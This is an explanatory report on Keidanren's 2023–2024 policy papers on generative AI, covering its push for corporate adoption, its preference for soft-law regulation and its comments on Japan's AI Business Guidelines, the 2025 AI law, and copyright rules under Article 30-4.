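# Keidanren's positions on generative AI, 2023–2024

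## What is Keidanren, and why did it urge companies to adopt generative AI?

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is the main lobby for big business in Japan. In 2023 and 2024 it published a series of papers on artificial intelligence, most of them in response to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content from patterns learned from large amounts of data. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2023 the Japanese government had set up an expert council on AI policy. Keidanren mainly argued that Japanese companies should start using AI throughout their business soon. Its requests on regulation, copyright and domestic computing power were all based on this view.

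### Who Keidanren speaks for

Keidanren had 1,512 member companies, 107 national industry associations and 47 regional economic bodies on 1 April 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023). It dates from August 1946 and took its present form in 2002, when it merged with Nikkeiren, the employers' federation that had handled labour relations. That merger helps explain why its papers on technology so often focus on the labour market. Masakazu Tokura of Sumitomo Chemical chaired Keidanren throughout 2023 and 2024. The vice-chairs in December 2023 came from Hitachi, NEC and NTT, which sell information technology, and from firms such as Nippon Steel and the brewer Asahi, which mostly buy it. Both sellers and buyers of the technology therefore helped lead the body that urged companies to adopt AI, though no document shows that the sellers shaped the text.

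Dozens of standing policy committees draft Keidanren's proposals. The Committee on Digital Economy handles AI, and its AI Utilization Strategy Taskforce issued the June 2023 paper under its own name. The longer October proposal carries only Keidanren's name. Keidanren's leaders often deliver published proposals to the responsible minister in person. They also have a more direct route to government, because Keidanren's chairs have sat on government councils since Hiroshi Okuda, chair from 2002 to 2006, joined the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy. Keidanren's AI papers have reached government meetings too. For example, a Cabinet Secretariat meeting received the Japanese outline of the 2019 strategy, Keidanren's *AI活用戦略* (2019), as one of its numbered documents.

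Governments listen partly because a single organisation can give them the combined view of most large employers, and partly because its leaders already take part in policy discussions. It is harder to tell how much this achieves. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Keidanren said that, by its own assessment, there had been "some progress" on about 60% of its deregulation requests for the year, and that the government's five-year plan for start-ups fully reflected its proposal. It made no such claim about AI, recording only the October proposal and its three headings.

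### The documents

- **19 February 2019:** Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019), with five principles and a guide for companies.
- **9 June 2023:** Keidanren's *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023), the taskforce's short response to ChatGPT.
- **17 October 2023:** Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023), the full proposal.
- **Early 2024:** comments on two ministries' draft AI guidelines for companies, absent from Keidanren's own dated list of that year's publications.
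- **6 February 2024:** Keidanren's *Joint Statement 2024 from US-Japan Digital Economy Private Working Group* (2024), issued with American business.
- **16 April 2024:** Keidanren's *日本産業の再飛躍へ* (2024) ("Towards a new leap for Japanese industry"), an industrial strategy with a long passage on AI and robots.
- **2024:** the business policy for fiscal 2024, Keidanren's plan of work for the year.

AI moved up the agenda in Keidanren's annual plans. The 2023 business policy listed it as one of several technologies that deserved research money, alongside semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. A year later, Keidanren named it among the main targets for joint public and private investment and, based on the October proposal, pledged to work for "AI-powered" companies and an AI-powered society.

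The February joint statement repeated, almost word for word, the October argument that the two countries' industries wanted to go beyond the debate on whether to use AI. Both governments welcomed the statement in *第14回デジタルエコノミーに関する日米対話に係る共同声明* (2024), a communiqué on their digital dialogue from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but this did not commit anyone to anything. In Keidanren's *Chairman Tokura's Statements and Comments at His Press Conference* (2024) of 9 December, Tokura presents "Future Design 2040", the federation's long-term vision, without mentioning AI.

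### From AI-ready to AI-powered

In both 2023 papers Keidanren wrote that its five principles of 2019 were "still universally applicable". They are:

1. Use AI to bring about "Society 5.0 for SDGs". Society 5.0 is the government's and Keidanren's name for a society that solves social problems with digital technology; the SDGs are the United Nations' development goals.
2. Use AI to make society more diverse and inclusive.
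3. Make companies, whole industries and the institutions of society "AI-ready", that is, prepared to use AI.
4. Develop "trusted quality AI". In 2019 this covered reliable data, fairness, accountability, transparency and the safety of the system as a whole.
5. Promote an appropriate understanding of AI, among users as well as engineers.

It is not surprising that the five principles survived, since none of them mentions a specific technology. When Keidanren wrote them, its example of advanced AI was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Because the principles are so general, they could outlast almost any change in the field, but they also give a company little help in deciding what to do about a chatbot.

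The third principle contains the practical content. An AI-ready company has prepared its managers, specialists, staff and data to use AI. Keidanren defined a further stage, "AI-powered", in June 2023 as meaning that "utilization of AI is a given throughout entire organizations". In October it extended the term to society, where people would enjoy the benefits of AI "in all areas".

Keidanren had set out the route in 2019 as a chart with five levels, and people outside Keidanren's membership read it too. Chukeiren (2020), the business federation of central Japan, referred companies to the guidelines when it wrote about digital reform. An imaginary maker of pump parts can illustrate the levels.

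At level 1, the firm has not started adopting AI. Machinists rely on experience and intuition, outside contractors run the computer systems, and the firm would need years to collect and combine its data. At level 2, with outside help, it tries a camera that spots scratches on one production line, and perhaps lets office staff draft letters with a chatbot. Managers talk about AI's potential but have no concrete strategy. By level 3, they have written AI into the business strategy, committed money and trained senior staff, and are close to automating existing workflows.

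At level 4, the company passes from AI-ready to AI-powered. Someone in top management understands AI and data, more than half the employees have a high level of AI literacy, and most operating data can be analyzed in near real time. AI also has to create value in the core business. The pump-parts maker might sell a service that predicts when a customer's pump will wear out, along with the part. At level 5, every engineer combines AI with a technical field, and the company opens some of its AI functions to others in the industry and sets out to change how the whole industry works.

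Only the chatbot in this example is generative AI, and it appears near the bottom. A company that had bought chatbot licences for its whole office could therefore call itself an AI user and still be at level 2. The chart predates ChatGPT. Keidanren promised in June 2023 to revise the guidelines as generative AI spread, but the October proposal contained no new version.

### The argument for adoption

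Keidanren's case has four steps, and they are not equally strong.

Keidanren's case for adopting AI starts from its October 2023 argument that advances in AI are irreversible, so stopping development or use "is not a realistic option". The Japanese outline of the same proposal, *AI活用戦略 Ⅱ* (2023), calls "whether to use AI" a debate of the past. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that any given company should adopt AI, since it could still be a poor investment for that company. Keidanren seems to have recognized this. In June its taskforce warned against making the use of AI an end in itself, and in October it wrote that people must feel benefits "commensurate with the costs".

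Keidanren was more worried about companies holding back from using AI, and had been for years. In 2019, its taskforce commented on a ministry panel's AI guidelines in *AI ガバナンス検討会の検討についての意見*. The taskforce accepted that the guidelines were not binding but feared that they would still discourage companies from using AI. It asked the panel to retitle the document as a consideration of issues, because companies might take the existing title, "AI utilization guidelines", to mean that they had to satisfy every item.

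Keidanren's main argument was productivity. It wrote that AI raises productivity and promotes innovation "in all kinds of industries", and concluded that active use was "the only conceivable approach". It did not estimate the gain, though Japanese productivity certainly had room to rise. Chukeiren had cited a comparison in which American, British, German and French labour productivity was at least twice Japan's in wholesale and retail, and around three times Japan's in information and communications. It also cited a McKinsey calculation that technology might replace 56% of Japanese jobs, against an average of 50% across 54 countries and regions. These figures predate generative AI, and they measure how much could change rather than how much AI would deliver.

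Keidanren's October 2023 proposal gives the shrinking workforce only one sentence. In its April 2024 industrial strategy, however, Keidanren called labour shortage the country's most serious problem and named AI and robots as an effective answer. It asked for about three years of concentrated investment, backed by budgets, tax measures and deregulation. I think the later argument is better because it identifies a need that Japanese firms already have.

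Third, Keidanren reasoned that by becoming "a dominant AI user" early, Japan could take a leading part in writing international rules. In June, its taskforce had instead tied Japan's international influence to the ability to build its own models. Neither argument fits the events of 2023 very well. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on common principles for advanced AI, because it held the G7 presidency that year, and Keidanren itself thought at the time that the country was far behind in the largest models.

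Finally, Keidanren argued that Japan had competitive strengths, including high-quality data from manufacturing and healthcare, a reputation for precise and reliable products, and games, anime and manga with a worldwide audience. It had made much of this argument before. In slides for a Cabinet Office council before the 2019 strategy, its AI principles taskforce described Japan as a lap behind but added that the country had tended to succeed in the second round. The 2019 strategy then presented real-world data and shop-floor skill as sources of advantage. Keidanren added entertainment in 2023, a natural choice once software could generate pictures and video.

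Keidanren's own chart weakens its claim that Japan's store of high-quality data is a strength. A level 1 company needs years to gather and integrate its records, and a level 2 company has only some of its records in a form that can be analysed. If many manufacturers are at those levels, Japan has yet to build that store of data.

### Retraining, movement of labour and AI for science

If AI takes over part of people's work, they will need retraining. In June 2023, Keidanren called for reskilling for people moving into growth industries and basic AI skills for workers of all kinds. Its October proposal asked government and business to "explore the possibilities" for smoother movement of labour and for continuing education, which is less urgent language than the proposal uses elsewhere.

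Keidanren's April 2024 strategy is more definite, asking the government to improve job matching, shift the employment safety net from preserving existing jobs towards helping people change jobs, and speed up work on a system of money settlements for dismissals found to be invalid. It also called on companies to invest more in training. Keidanren expected AI and robots to replace some labour but thought skilled craft workers and essential workers were hard to replace and more important than before.

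This creates a difficulty that Keidanren did not work through. The Star's *AI will reduce Japan's workforce in next 10 years, executives say* (2026) reports that the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper asked 41 leaders of major Japanese companies about generative AI in late 2025. Eighteen expected it to reduce their workforce, five of them by 10% or more, while fifteen expected no effect on employment and one expected an increase. Many expected cuts in data entry, document preparation and call centres. Because Japan is short of workers, these cuts need not cause unemployment. But the unfilled jobs are often in construction or care, and training clerks to use AI does not qualify them for that work.

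Keidanren wanted Japan to lead in "AI for science". The idea was to combine AI with robotics, where Keidanren saw a Japanese advantage, so that systems would form and test hypotheses by themselves as well as speed up existing laboratory work. The proposal contained no programme or budget for this. In April 2024, Keidanren gave a concrete reason for pursuing it, citing materials informatics, the use of AI and other digital methods to develop new materials. Japan is strong in materials, but if foreign competitors get ahead in these methods, its industry could lose that position even with excellent factories.

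### How far companies had got

Keidanren wrote in October 2023 that, by some accounts, other countries were leaving Japan "in the dust" on generative AI, but gave no figures. A survey by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications supports those accounts. It put business use of generative AI at 46.8% in Japan, 84.7% in the United States and 84.4% in China. The ministry published these numbers in its 2024 white paper, and JUAS, an association of companies that use information systems, still relied on them in its March 2026 guidance, *生成AI活用ガイドライン*.

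Even 46.8% probably overstates adoption in Japan by Keidanren's standard, since a firm at level 2 can answer yes to such a question. JUAS wrote its guidance to turn the large majority who were not yet using generative AI into everyday users, which is still far short of a company where AI is "a given". Access Partnership's *AIギャップの解消* (2025) ("Closing the AI gap") also described adoption in Japan as still low, but the consultancy prepared that report for Workday, a software vendor with an interest in the gap. According to The Star, only 14 of the 41 executives in the Yomiuri's sample said they used AI in management. That sample is tiny, though it consists of the kind of company Keidanren represents.

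So Keidanren's diagnosis was about right, but its proposal gives no way to check whether it changed anything. It sets no target for the share of companies using AI, no date for them to reach level 4, no number of workers to retrain and no amount of money.

Keidanren set no target for generative AI adoption, though it had set numerical targets in other areas. It had called for ten times as many start-ups by 2027 and for women to hold 30% of board positions by 2030. In January 2025 it set a goal of ¥135 trillion in annual domestic capital spending by fiscal 2030 and ¥200 trillion by fiscal 2040, and hoped some of it would go to AI, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. The vision that Tokura presented without mentioning AI also included a figure, a nominal GDP of ¥1,000 trillion in fiscal 2040, according to Jiji Press' *Keidanren Calls for 1,000-T.-Yen GDP in FY 2040*. An adoption target would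 have been easy to add, but it would have been awkward for members who missed it.

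## How did Keidanren want the risks governed, and how did it work with the AI Strategy Council?

Keidanren wanted the government to regulate uses of AI that affect human life and human rights, and to restrict other uses as little as possible. It preferred soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that carry no legal penalty. The government took much the same approach. Its expert panel, the AI Strategy Council, set out the issues in May 2023, and two ministries then wrote the AI Guidelines for Business. Keidanren commented on the guidelines in detail, but its known dealings with the Council were limited.

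### The Council and the "command center"

On 9 May 2023 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party gave Prime Minister Fumio Kishida a white paper on AI strategy, and the government set up the AI Strategy Council that month. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. On 26 May the Council published its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, which listed seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal information, crime becoming easier to commit, disinformation that destabilises society, more sophisticated cyberattacks, the handling of generative AI in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment.

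Two weeks later, Keidanren's taskforce cited the summary in two notes to its June paper. In one, it recorded only that the Council had summarised the issues. In the other, it used the summary to support a concern that schoolchildren who cannot spot an AI's mistakes may think less for themselves. The taskforce neither praised nor criticised the Council, and the October proposal does not mention the Council.

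In both papers, Keidanren asked for a government "command center". In June, it wanted the center to produce a single national strategy for AI, other digital technologies and data. In October, it was blunter, warning against a "superficial strategy" that merely collected the ministries' existing short-term projects. The Council was by then five months old, so Keidanren evidently thought the existing arrangements were too weak. But it did not blame the Council or propose making it the command center.

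Keidanren supported stronger central direction of AI policy, but no known statement by its chair, Tokura, endorses the AI Strategy Council outright.

### Which uses to regulate, and who is responsible

Keidanren's main rule, set out in its October proposal, was that AI affecting human life, human rights, society "or other fundamental matters" needs appropriate regulation, and that the government should not restrict other uses excessively. This is close to what regulators call a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the possible harm. Under this rule, a system that ranks patients for surgery would face regulation that one for drafting sales letters would not.

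Many uses are harder to classify, and Keidanren provided neither a list nor a test for doing so. Software that screens job applicants, for example, affects people's rights, but companies buy it as an ordinary office tool. Keidanren also did not explain whether appropriate regulation meant a statute with penalties or just a stricter guideline. These omissions make its position hard to compare with the European Union's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses and enforces its requirements with fines.

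Keidanren was clearer about who should do the work. It wanted the government to spell out the responsibilities of developers, of service providers that build on someone else's model, and of users. With the hiring software, the developer might check its training data for bias, the provider might tell employers where the tool is unreliable, and the employer might decide when a person should review the result. This division is practical because a developer cannot see how an employer uses a score and an employer cannot inspect the training data. It also spreads the burden, which Keidanren openly intended when it warned against "excessive demands" on developers and providers.

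Keidanren did not reject law, but it asked the government to leave room for norms, market principles and soft law as well, and to make any guidelines "highly foreseeable and specific". These requests are in tension, since a detailed guideline starts to resemble a rulebook. Keidanren's AI taskforce had suggested a way to reconcile them in 2019, in the same comment that warned of guidelines putting companies off AI. It said guidelines should separate the minimum that every company ought to observe from points that matter only in some fields, and state which points conflict with one another. It added that they might also encourage companies to settle duties between themselves by contract.

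Keidanren also wanted Japan's rules to stay consistent with those of other countries, and above all with the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. It worried that some countries might restrict AI too much, and that some might force Japanese companies to hand over technology by demanding that they disclose data, algorithms or models. So it wanted Japan to help write the international rules, in the OECD as well as the G7, and to resist such demands.

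### From the Council's summary to the guidelines

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry merged three earlier texts into the guidelines: a 2017 draft on developing AI, a 2019 guideline on using it and a 2022 guideline on governance. They said in their consultation notice that they produced the new document because the Council had pointed to a need to revise existing guidance in light of generative AI.

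Keidanren's taskforce had wanted the ministry to rename the 2019 text. Ten weeks after the complaint, the ministry published it, still titled "AI Utilization Guidelines", with a subtitle describing it as a practical reference. Five years later, it became part of a longer guideline.

The two ministries opened the merged draft to comment from 20 January to 19 February 2024. They received 441 comments from 47 companies and other organisations and 3,506 from individuals, and reported version 1.0 to the Council on 19 April. The guidelines address companies that develop, provide or use AI, a division much like Keidanren's. They leave out people who use AI outside business, although in June 2023 Keidanren had wanted end users to do their part too. A separate list of eleven points for advanced AI comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, and the ministries refused to soften its wording because they were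 quoting the Japanese translation of the G7 text.

### Keidanren's comments on the draft

The ministries' reply to the comments has two parts. Part A deals with the text of the draft, and part B with other frequent comments, such as those on copyright or on whether Japan should allow generative AI at all. Fourteen rows name Keidanren, all in part A, and six of them led to a change in the text. The ministries limited each comment to 400 characters and summarised what they received, so the rows give only the gist of Keidanren's requests.

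In the table, JEITA is the main association of Japanese electronics companies, and "Noted" means the ministries promised only to consider the point in future revisions.

| Subject | Named with Keidanren | Request in the row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder expectations | JEITA | Separate these from legal compliance | Changed |
| Definition of AI | JEITA and four others | Clarify the definition and its examples | No change |
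| Benefits | JEITA, Japan Association of New Economy | Explain what companies gain; add creativity and scientific discovery | Noted |
| Types of risk | None | Name the risks to manage and ways to estimate their impact | Noted; annex has details |
| Over-reliance and manipulation | Google | Narrow the wording | Changed |
| Human judgement | JEITA, Microsoft, SAS | Avoid implying that AI always needs a human in the decision | Refused |
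| Information for stakeholders | JEITA | Present the list as examples | Changed |
| Sharing information | None | Explain why providers and users should inform developers | Changed |
| Accountability | None | Use a narrower Japanese term | Noted |
| What to explain, and to whom | Four others | Give specifics | Noted |
| Fair competition | JEITA, Google and others | Avoid overlap with other laws; address manipulated rankings | No change |
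| Datasets | None | Present the list as examples | Changed |
| Environment | AI Governance Association | Describe practical measures | Noted |
| Duties of business users | JEITA, Google | Soften duties to inform people and answer enquiries | Changed |

In the first row, the draft said that companies should act in line with local law and stakeholders' expectations. Keidanren and JEITA replied that companies must obey the law but decide for themselves how far to meet other people's expectations. The ministries accepted their wording almost exactly, so the guidelines say that companies "should" comply with local law but are only expected to respond to stakeholders' requests.

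The draft guidelines asked companies to consider involving a person, so that AI would not make unfair decisions alone. Keidanren requested wording that nobody could read as requiring this every time, but the ministries kept their sentence because they thought companies should always consider whether a person needs to be involved. They added that the guidelines already let each company act according to the nature of the system and its own resources. Keidanren could therefore accept the result, since companies only had to consider human involvement and could decide against it.

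Most of these results are not Keidanren's alone, since it shares ten of the fourteen rows with others, including seven with JEITA. A shared row can be misleading. In the row on benefits, the request to explain what companies gain matches, word for word, a sentence in the separate submission of the Japan Association of New Economy, a rival business lobby led by Hiroshi Mikitani. JEITA may well have written the other half of the row, about creativity and scientific discovery, because it made a very similar request to the government a year later.

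Keidanren is the only name in four rows, and two of those led to changes. One was the small edit on datasets. For the other, Keidanren had asked why a company that receives an AI system should pass information back to its developer, and the ministries added a passage to the guidelines saying that providers and users are expected to tell developers what explanations they need.

Keidanren's unsuccessful request on accountability would have mattered more. The draft used a loanword for "accountability", which a footnote defined as including legal responsibility. Keidanren wanted to replace it with a Japanese term meaning a duty to explain. It argued that this would distinguish the idea more clearly from transparency, but the change would also have narrowed the principle.

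The draft declared that companies had a duty to use AI to improve society, and the ministries softened this after JEITA and others objected. Surprisingly, Keidanren does not appear in that row, although it had urged every company to adopt AI. It is also missing from the part B row for supporters of soft law, which lists Google, Microsoft, SoftBank and JEITA. Keidanren had stated its preference for soft law only months earlier, so this absence is not evidence that it had changed its mind. The Japan Association of New Economy was more guarded, reserving its final opinion on the guidelines and asking the government to check whether they amounted to excessive regulation.

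### Misinformation and AI literacy

In both 2023 papers, Keidanren treated false information mainly as a problem of education. In June its taskforce wrote that schools should teach children to "use AI correctly" by judging for themselves whether its output is accurate and authentic, instead of teaching them to avoid it. In October Keidanren proposed adding basic ethical and technical knowledge of AI to the curriculum at every stage of education. It also wanted agreement on when elementary and secondary schools should encourage AI or limit its use, depending on the children's abilities and the setting.

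The AI Strategy Council had listed disinformation and risks in schools separately, but Keidanren discussed disinformation mostly in the context of schools. That approach makes sense for a chatbot's mistakes, since a pupil who gets a wrong date can look it up in a textbook. It helps much less with deliberate deception. Someone who sees a fabricated video of a candidate the night before an election has not chosen to use AI and may have no quick way to check the video.

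Much work remained even on the educational remedy. In the 2024 consultation, a row naming consumer advisers and commercial broadcasters includes the view that schools and workplaces lack opportunities to learn about AI, along with a request for active support.

Other groups asked for more than education. The commercial broadcasters wanted AI companies to take technical steps against deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio. Some commenters wanted compulsory electronic watermarks, hidden marks that help identify AI-generated content, while industry groups wanted to limit them to realistic images and sound. No row on deepfakes or labelling in part A names Keidanren. The most closely related row that names Keidanren also names four other bodies. That row includes the argument that companies should warn people in advance that AI makes mistakes, because handling every report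 of an error could be too much work. It is unclear which of the five made this argument.

NTT, whose chairman was a Keidanren vice chair, took a much darker view in the *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI*, which it published with the Yomiuri newspaper group in April 2024. The two companies warned that unchecked generative AI could destroy trust in society and, at worst, bring down democracy and cause wars. They were most worried about its combination with the "attention economy", in which online services compete for people's time and so reward whatever attracts attention. They called for strict, enforceable law on the use of generative AI in elections and security. They also backed Originator Profile, a technology intended to help make online information trustworthy.

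The two positions overlap more than that language suggests. Outside the areas of special risk, NTT and the Yomiuri also wanted soft law for the time being, because legislation would take too long. Keidanren, for its part, wanted the government to regulate uses that affect society's fundamentals, which could easily include elections, though it never named them.

Keidanren differed more from NTT and the Yomiuri on who should bear the risk. NTT and the Yomiuri suggested that the business dealing directly with users should reduce and absorb it, whereas Keidanren wanted to spread responsibility among everyone involved. The Yomiuri also had its own interest, as a publisher that depends on people paying for reliable information.

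### Soft law or binding law

At a joint meeting of the ministries' own expert panels on 14 March 2024, a member named Shimamura objected that under soft law, a company handling high-risk AI could simply decide to ignore the guidelines (minutes in 総務省, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回）合同会議 議事概要*, 2024). Shimamura wanted incentives to follow them, such as official certification. Another member, Yoshinaga, reported hearing the opposite complaint from businesses, that the guidelines demanded too much. Yoshinaga answered that the checklists were only examples and companies could start with what they were able to do.

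Hirano, who chaired one of the panels, argued that soft law works in Japan, citing how people wore masks during the pandemic without being legally required to, but accepted that AI companies still had to prove the point by following the guidelines. The comparison is not very strong, because testing an AI system costs more than wearing a mask and outsiders rarely see the results, whereas anyone can see who is wearing a mask.

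One comment on the draft guidelines warned that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as binding in practice while foreign companies do not. If so, soft law may be unfair, since it puts a heavier burden on the companies that follow it. Keidanren made a milder version of this complaint in 2019. The complaint can support either weaker guidelines or a binding law for everyone.

In 2024, the government considered AI legislation through a study group under the Council. In its draft interim report, the group proposed to respect companies' own efforts and limit legal regulation to problems that those efforts could not be expected to solve. It invited comments from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, and its secretariat counted 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The listed organisations include JEITA, Hitachi, NEC and the NTT Data Group, but not Keidanren. Keidanren may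 have made its views known in other ways, but changes that came from this consultation cannot be attributed to Keidanren.

Many individuals wanted a law with penalties. They argued that guidelines had failed to stop deepfake pornography, harassment of artists and the unauthorised use of creative work as training data. The secretariat answered that criminal and other laws already covered misuse, and added examples to the report. It also added a plan for the government to consider guidance on reducing harmful output and on disclosing information about AI systems and their training data. Existing law can punish someone who publishes a defamatory fake, but it helps less when the victim cannot find out who made it.

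Companies did not all agree either. The Japan Association of New Economy thought penalties would discourage research and that duties without penalties would be enough. SoftBank worried that foreign companies might weigh the penalties against the profits and operate in legal grey areas, and wanted the same rules for everyone. JEITA questioned the report's assumption that companies in Japan are law-abiding, because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used there.

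Parliament passed the AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law requires companies to cooperate with government policy on AI and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. The government stayed with the lighter approach to penalties. It can give a company guidance or advice after an investigation, but the AI law itself provides no fine. The law also created an AI headquarters of government ministers under the prime minister. This closely resembles the command centre that Keidanren had requested twice in 2023, but no document shows that the idea came from Keidanren. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan under the law in December 2025.

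## What did Keidanren want from copyright law?

Keidanren wanted companies to know in advance what they could train AI on and what they could safely publish with it. It also wanted some of the profit to go back to the owners of the training material. It asked the government for a clearer explanation of the main rule on training, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, but did not ask for the rule to be widened or narrowed. The rule was already among the most permissive in the world.

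### What Article 30-4 allows

Article 30-4 took effect on 1 January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT was released. It lets anyone use a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses nor to let others enjoy them. In its interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2024), the government's study group on AI and intellectual property quotes the clause and points out that data analysis is one of the purposes listed. A company can therefore copy a million novels without permission to find statistical patterns in Japanese, even if it plans to sell the result.

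The company does need permission if its use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the kind of work and the way the company uses it. The usual example is a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A developer who copied it without paying would deprive the owner of the sale the database was made for.

Generative AI made both limits hard to apply. A model might analyse an illustrator's drawings and then produce new ones for people to enjoy, so it is no longer obvious that the copying had nothing to do with enjoyment. The possible harm is also much larger. The Recording Industry Association of Japan (2024) argued in its comment on the government's draft copyright guidance that nobody preparing the 2018 revision of the law had considered software that learns from existing works and quickly produces large numbers of competing ones. Creators of manga,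 anime, film and music increasingly objected as the output improved, according to National Law Review's *Japan’s New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024), and Japan acquired a reputation as a "machine learning paradise".

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive also permits data mining for profit, but unlike Japan's clause, it lets owners opt out by reserving their rights, for instance in a form that software can read.

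### From an open question to a list of requests

In June 2023 Keidanren's taskforce mostly described the problem and did not favour any particular answer. It explained Article 30-4 and its exception, then listed three situations that needed suitable rules, possibly including soft law: a developer trains AI on protected material, someone claims rights in what the AI produced, and the output infringes another person's rights.

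By October, Keidanren had dropped the second situation and was making requests about the first and third. On training, it asked the government to take account of the "unique properties of generative AI", clarify where Article 30-4 applies, and provide more examples and precedents. It neither proposed nor opposed an opt-out, but said that if Japan introduced one, businesses using the works should not face "excessive limitations or burdens". On outputs, it wanted a clearer explanation of similarity and dependence, the two tests for infringement, and seminars and videos to teach creators and users about them.

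Keidanren also did not want users to bear the risk of infringement, or service providers to bear all of it. It asked Japan to examine a system that would return appropriate profits to rights holders "in accordance with the actual state of training data use", as far as the technology allowed. The system was also meant to protect users from public criticism, so Keidanren was evidently worried about companies' reputations as well as lawsuits.

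### A mascot that looks familiar

A hypothetical example illustrates how these requests might work. A rice-cracker maker's marketing team asks an image generator for a cheerful rice ball in red boots and gets a figure that closely resembles the hero of a picture book. The company prints the figure on every packet, and the book's illustrator complains.

Article 30-4 probably protects the developer who copied the picture book to train the model. It does not protect the rice-cracker maker, because putting a mascot on a packet is not data analysis. The company infringes only if the mascot is similar to the book's artwork and depends on it. The mascot is similar if people can directly recognise the book's creative expression in it, such as the particular face and proportions. A shared idea or general drawing style is not enough. The mascot is dependent if it draws on the book, so a pure coincidence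 does not infringe.

Dependence is harder to judge when a machine does the drawing. In January 2024 an expert subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, published draft guidance that distinguished three cases:

- The team typed in the character's name. It knew the book, so there is dependence.
- Nobody on the team knew the character, but the developer had trained the model on the book. A court would normally presume dependence. The company could rebut this by showing, for example, that technical measures keep the expression of training works out of the output.
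- The team did not know the book and the model had not learned from it. Dependence is unlikely.

In the second case, the rice-cracker maker might have to scrap its packets even though nobody there knew of the book. It would owe damages only if it had acted deliberately or negligently. The provider of the image generator could also be liable, especially if the tool often produced lookalikes, or if the provider knew this was likely and took no technical steps to prevent it. The user would bear more of the blame if the prompt named the character.

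The clearer tests Keidanren requested would have helped, since the team could have checked the mascot against good examples before printing. Keidanren's request to spare users the risk goes much further, and it did not explain who would bear that risk instead. If the rice-cracker maker pays nothing and the provider pays only part, the model's developer or the illustrator bears the rest of the loss. A provider could promise by contract to cover its customers' losses, but it would then bear most of the risk.

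The illustrator might receive a fee for the book's use in training, but it is hard to tell how much one picture book contributed to a model. A trained model contains a vast array of numbers, and the study group observed that people generally cannot work out what any single one means. A fee for training also might not settle the complaint about the packets.

### Users of AI and owners of content

Keidanren also speaks for the content industries, which helps explain why it left so much open. It set up a Creative Economy Committee in June 2022 and published the committee's proposal, *Entertainment Contents ∞ 2023*, in April 2023. The proposal called for support for creators in manga, anime, games, live-action film and drama, and music (Keidanren, 2023). Keidanren wanted overseas sales of Japanese content to grow from ¥4.5 trillion in 2021 to ¥15–20 trillion in 2033. It also wanted tougher action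 against piracy, including diplomatic pressure, and cited an estimate of ¥1 trillion for the market in pirated manga.

Generative AI appears only at the end of that proposal, among issues to address later. It is listed after foreign takeovers of famous characters and a database of freelancers' work. Keidanren wrote that industry and government had to consider how to treat generative AI as both a risk and an opportunity. The committee had consulted more than 50 companies, organisations and experts, and admitted that agreeing on a common position had been extremely difficult even without settling the AI question.

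Six months later, Keidanren asked the government to keep the burden light for developers who copy manga to train AI. With its proposal to return profits, Keidanren tried to reconcile this with the interests of manga's copyright owners, who might accept the copying if they earned something from it. Keidanren warned that without such a system, the use of Japanese content would be "unregulated" and the country would lose money. Owners could also gain from image and video models built on Japanese content.

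The idea is reasonable, but Keidanren did not say how much anyone should pay. A payment large enough to matter to illustrators might well count as an excessive burden for developers. Another obstacle, which Keidanren itself raised, is that the rights to Japanese content are split among more holders than in other countries. For a single anime, a developer might have to deal with the manga artist, the publisher, the studio and the record company. Keidanren asked for more efficient handling of rights and "extraordinary efforts" by government and business, but did not say what those efforts would be.

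Asking the government to "clarify" Article 30-4 also let Keidanren avoid choosing between its members. A game company could hope that clarification would restrict training, while a software company could hope that it would confirm the freedom to train.

### How other industries responded

The consultation on the draft guidance ran from 23 January to 12 February 2024 and drew nearly 25,000 comments. Keidanren is not known to have submitted one under its own name, so any comparison with other groups has to use its October requests.

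The Recording Industry Association wanted a narrower Article 30-4. It argued that harm to the copyright owner should include lost licensing income, and that AI music flooding subscription services could cause unreasonable prejudice even if no individual song infringed. It wanted developers to keep records of the works they train on and disclose those records to the people concerned. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof on dependence, because an outsider can hardly find out what a model was trained on. Keidanren shared the association's concern for creators' income but had not asked for any of these duties.

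By contrast, JEITA, the electronics association, thought the draft put too much emphasis on the liability of AI companies and would discourage development. In its comment on the draft, JEITA (2024) wrote that the user should be primarily liable for an infringing output, since the result depends so heavily on the prompt. It also questioned the presumption of dependence, arguing that training turns a work into parameters, which might be only ideas.

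Keidanren, by contrast, had wanted to shield users. It had often agreed with JEITA about the business guidelines, but many of Keidanren's members buy AI, while JEITA's members commented as companies that develop and promote it. Keidanren also wanted Japan to develop AI from which specific data could be deleted after training, whereas JEITA stressed how difficult and costly it is to retrain a finished model.

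Keidanren's position is closest to that of the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE). In its comments, JANE praised the draft highly but feared that the presumption of dependence would make companies hesitate to use AI, since users seldom know what the training data contains. It asked for concrete ways to avoid infringement and a clearer line between style and creative expression. It also wanted the government to help build a licensing market through soft law, a more specific proposal for paying creators than Keidanren's.

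### What the 2024 guidance settled

The subcommittee revised the draft on 29 February and published the final guidance on 15 March. It kept Article 30-4 but explained that the article does not apply if even one of a developer's purposes is enjoyment. A developer therefore needs permission to train an existing model further on one illustrator's drawings with the intention of reproducing their creative expression.

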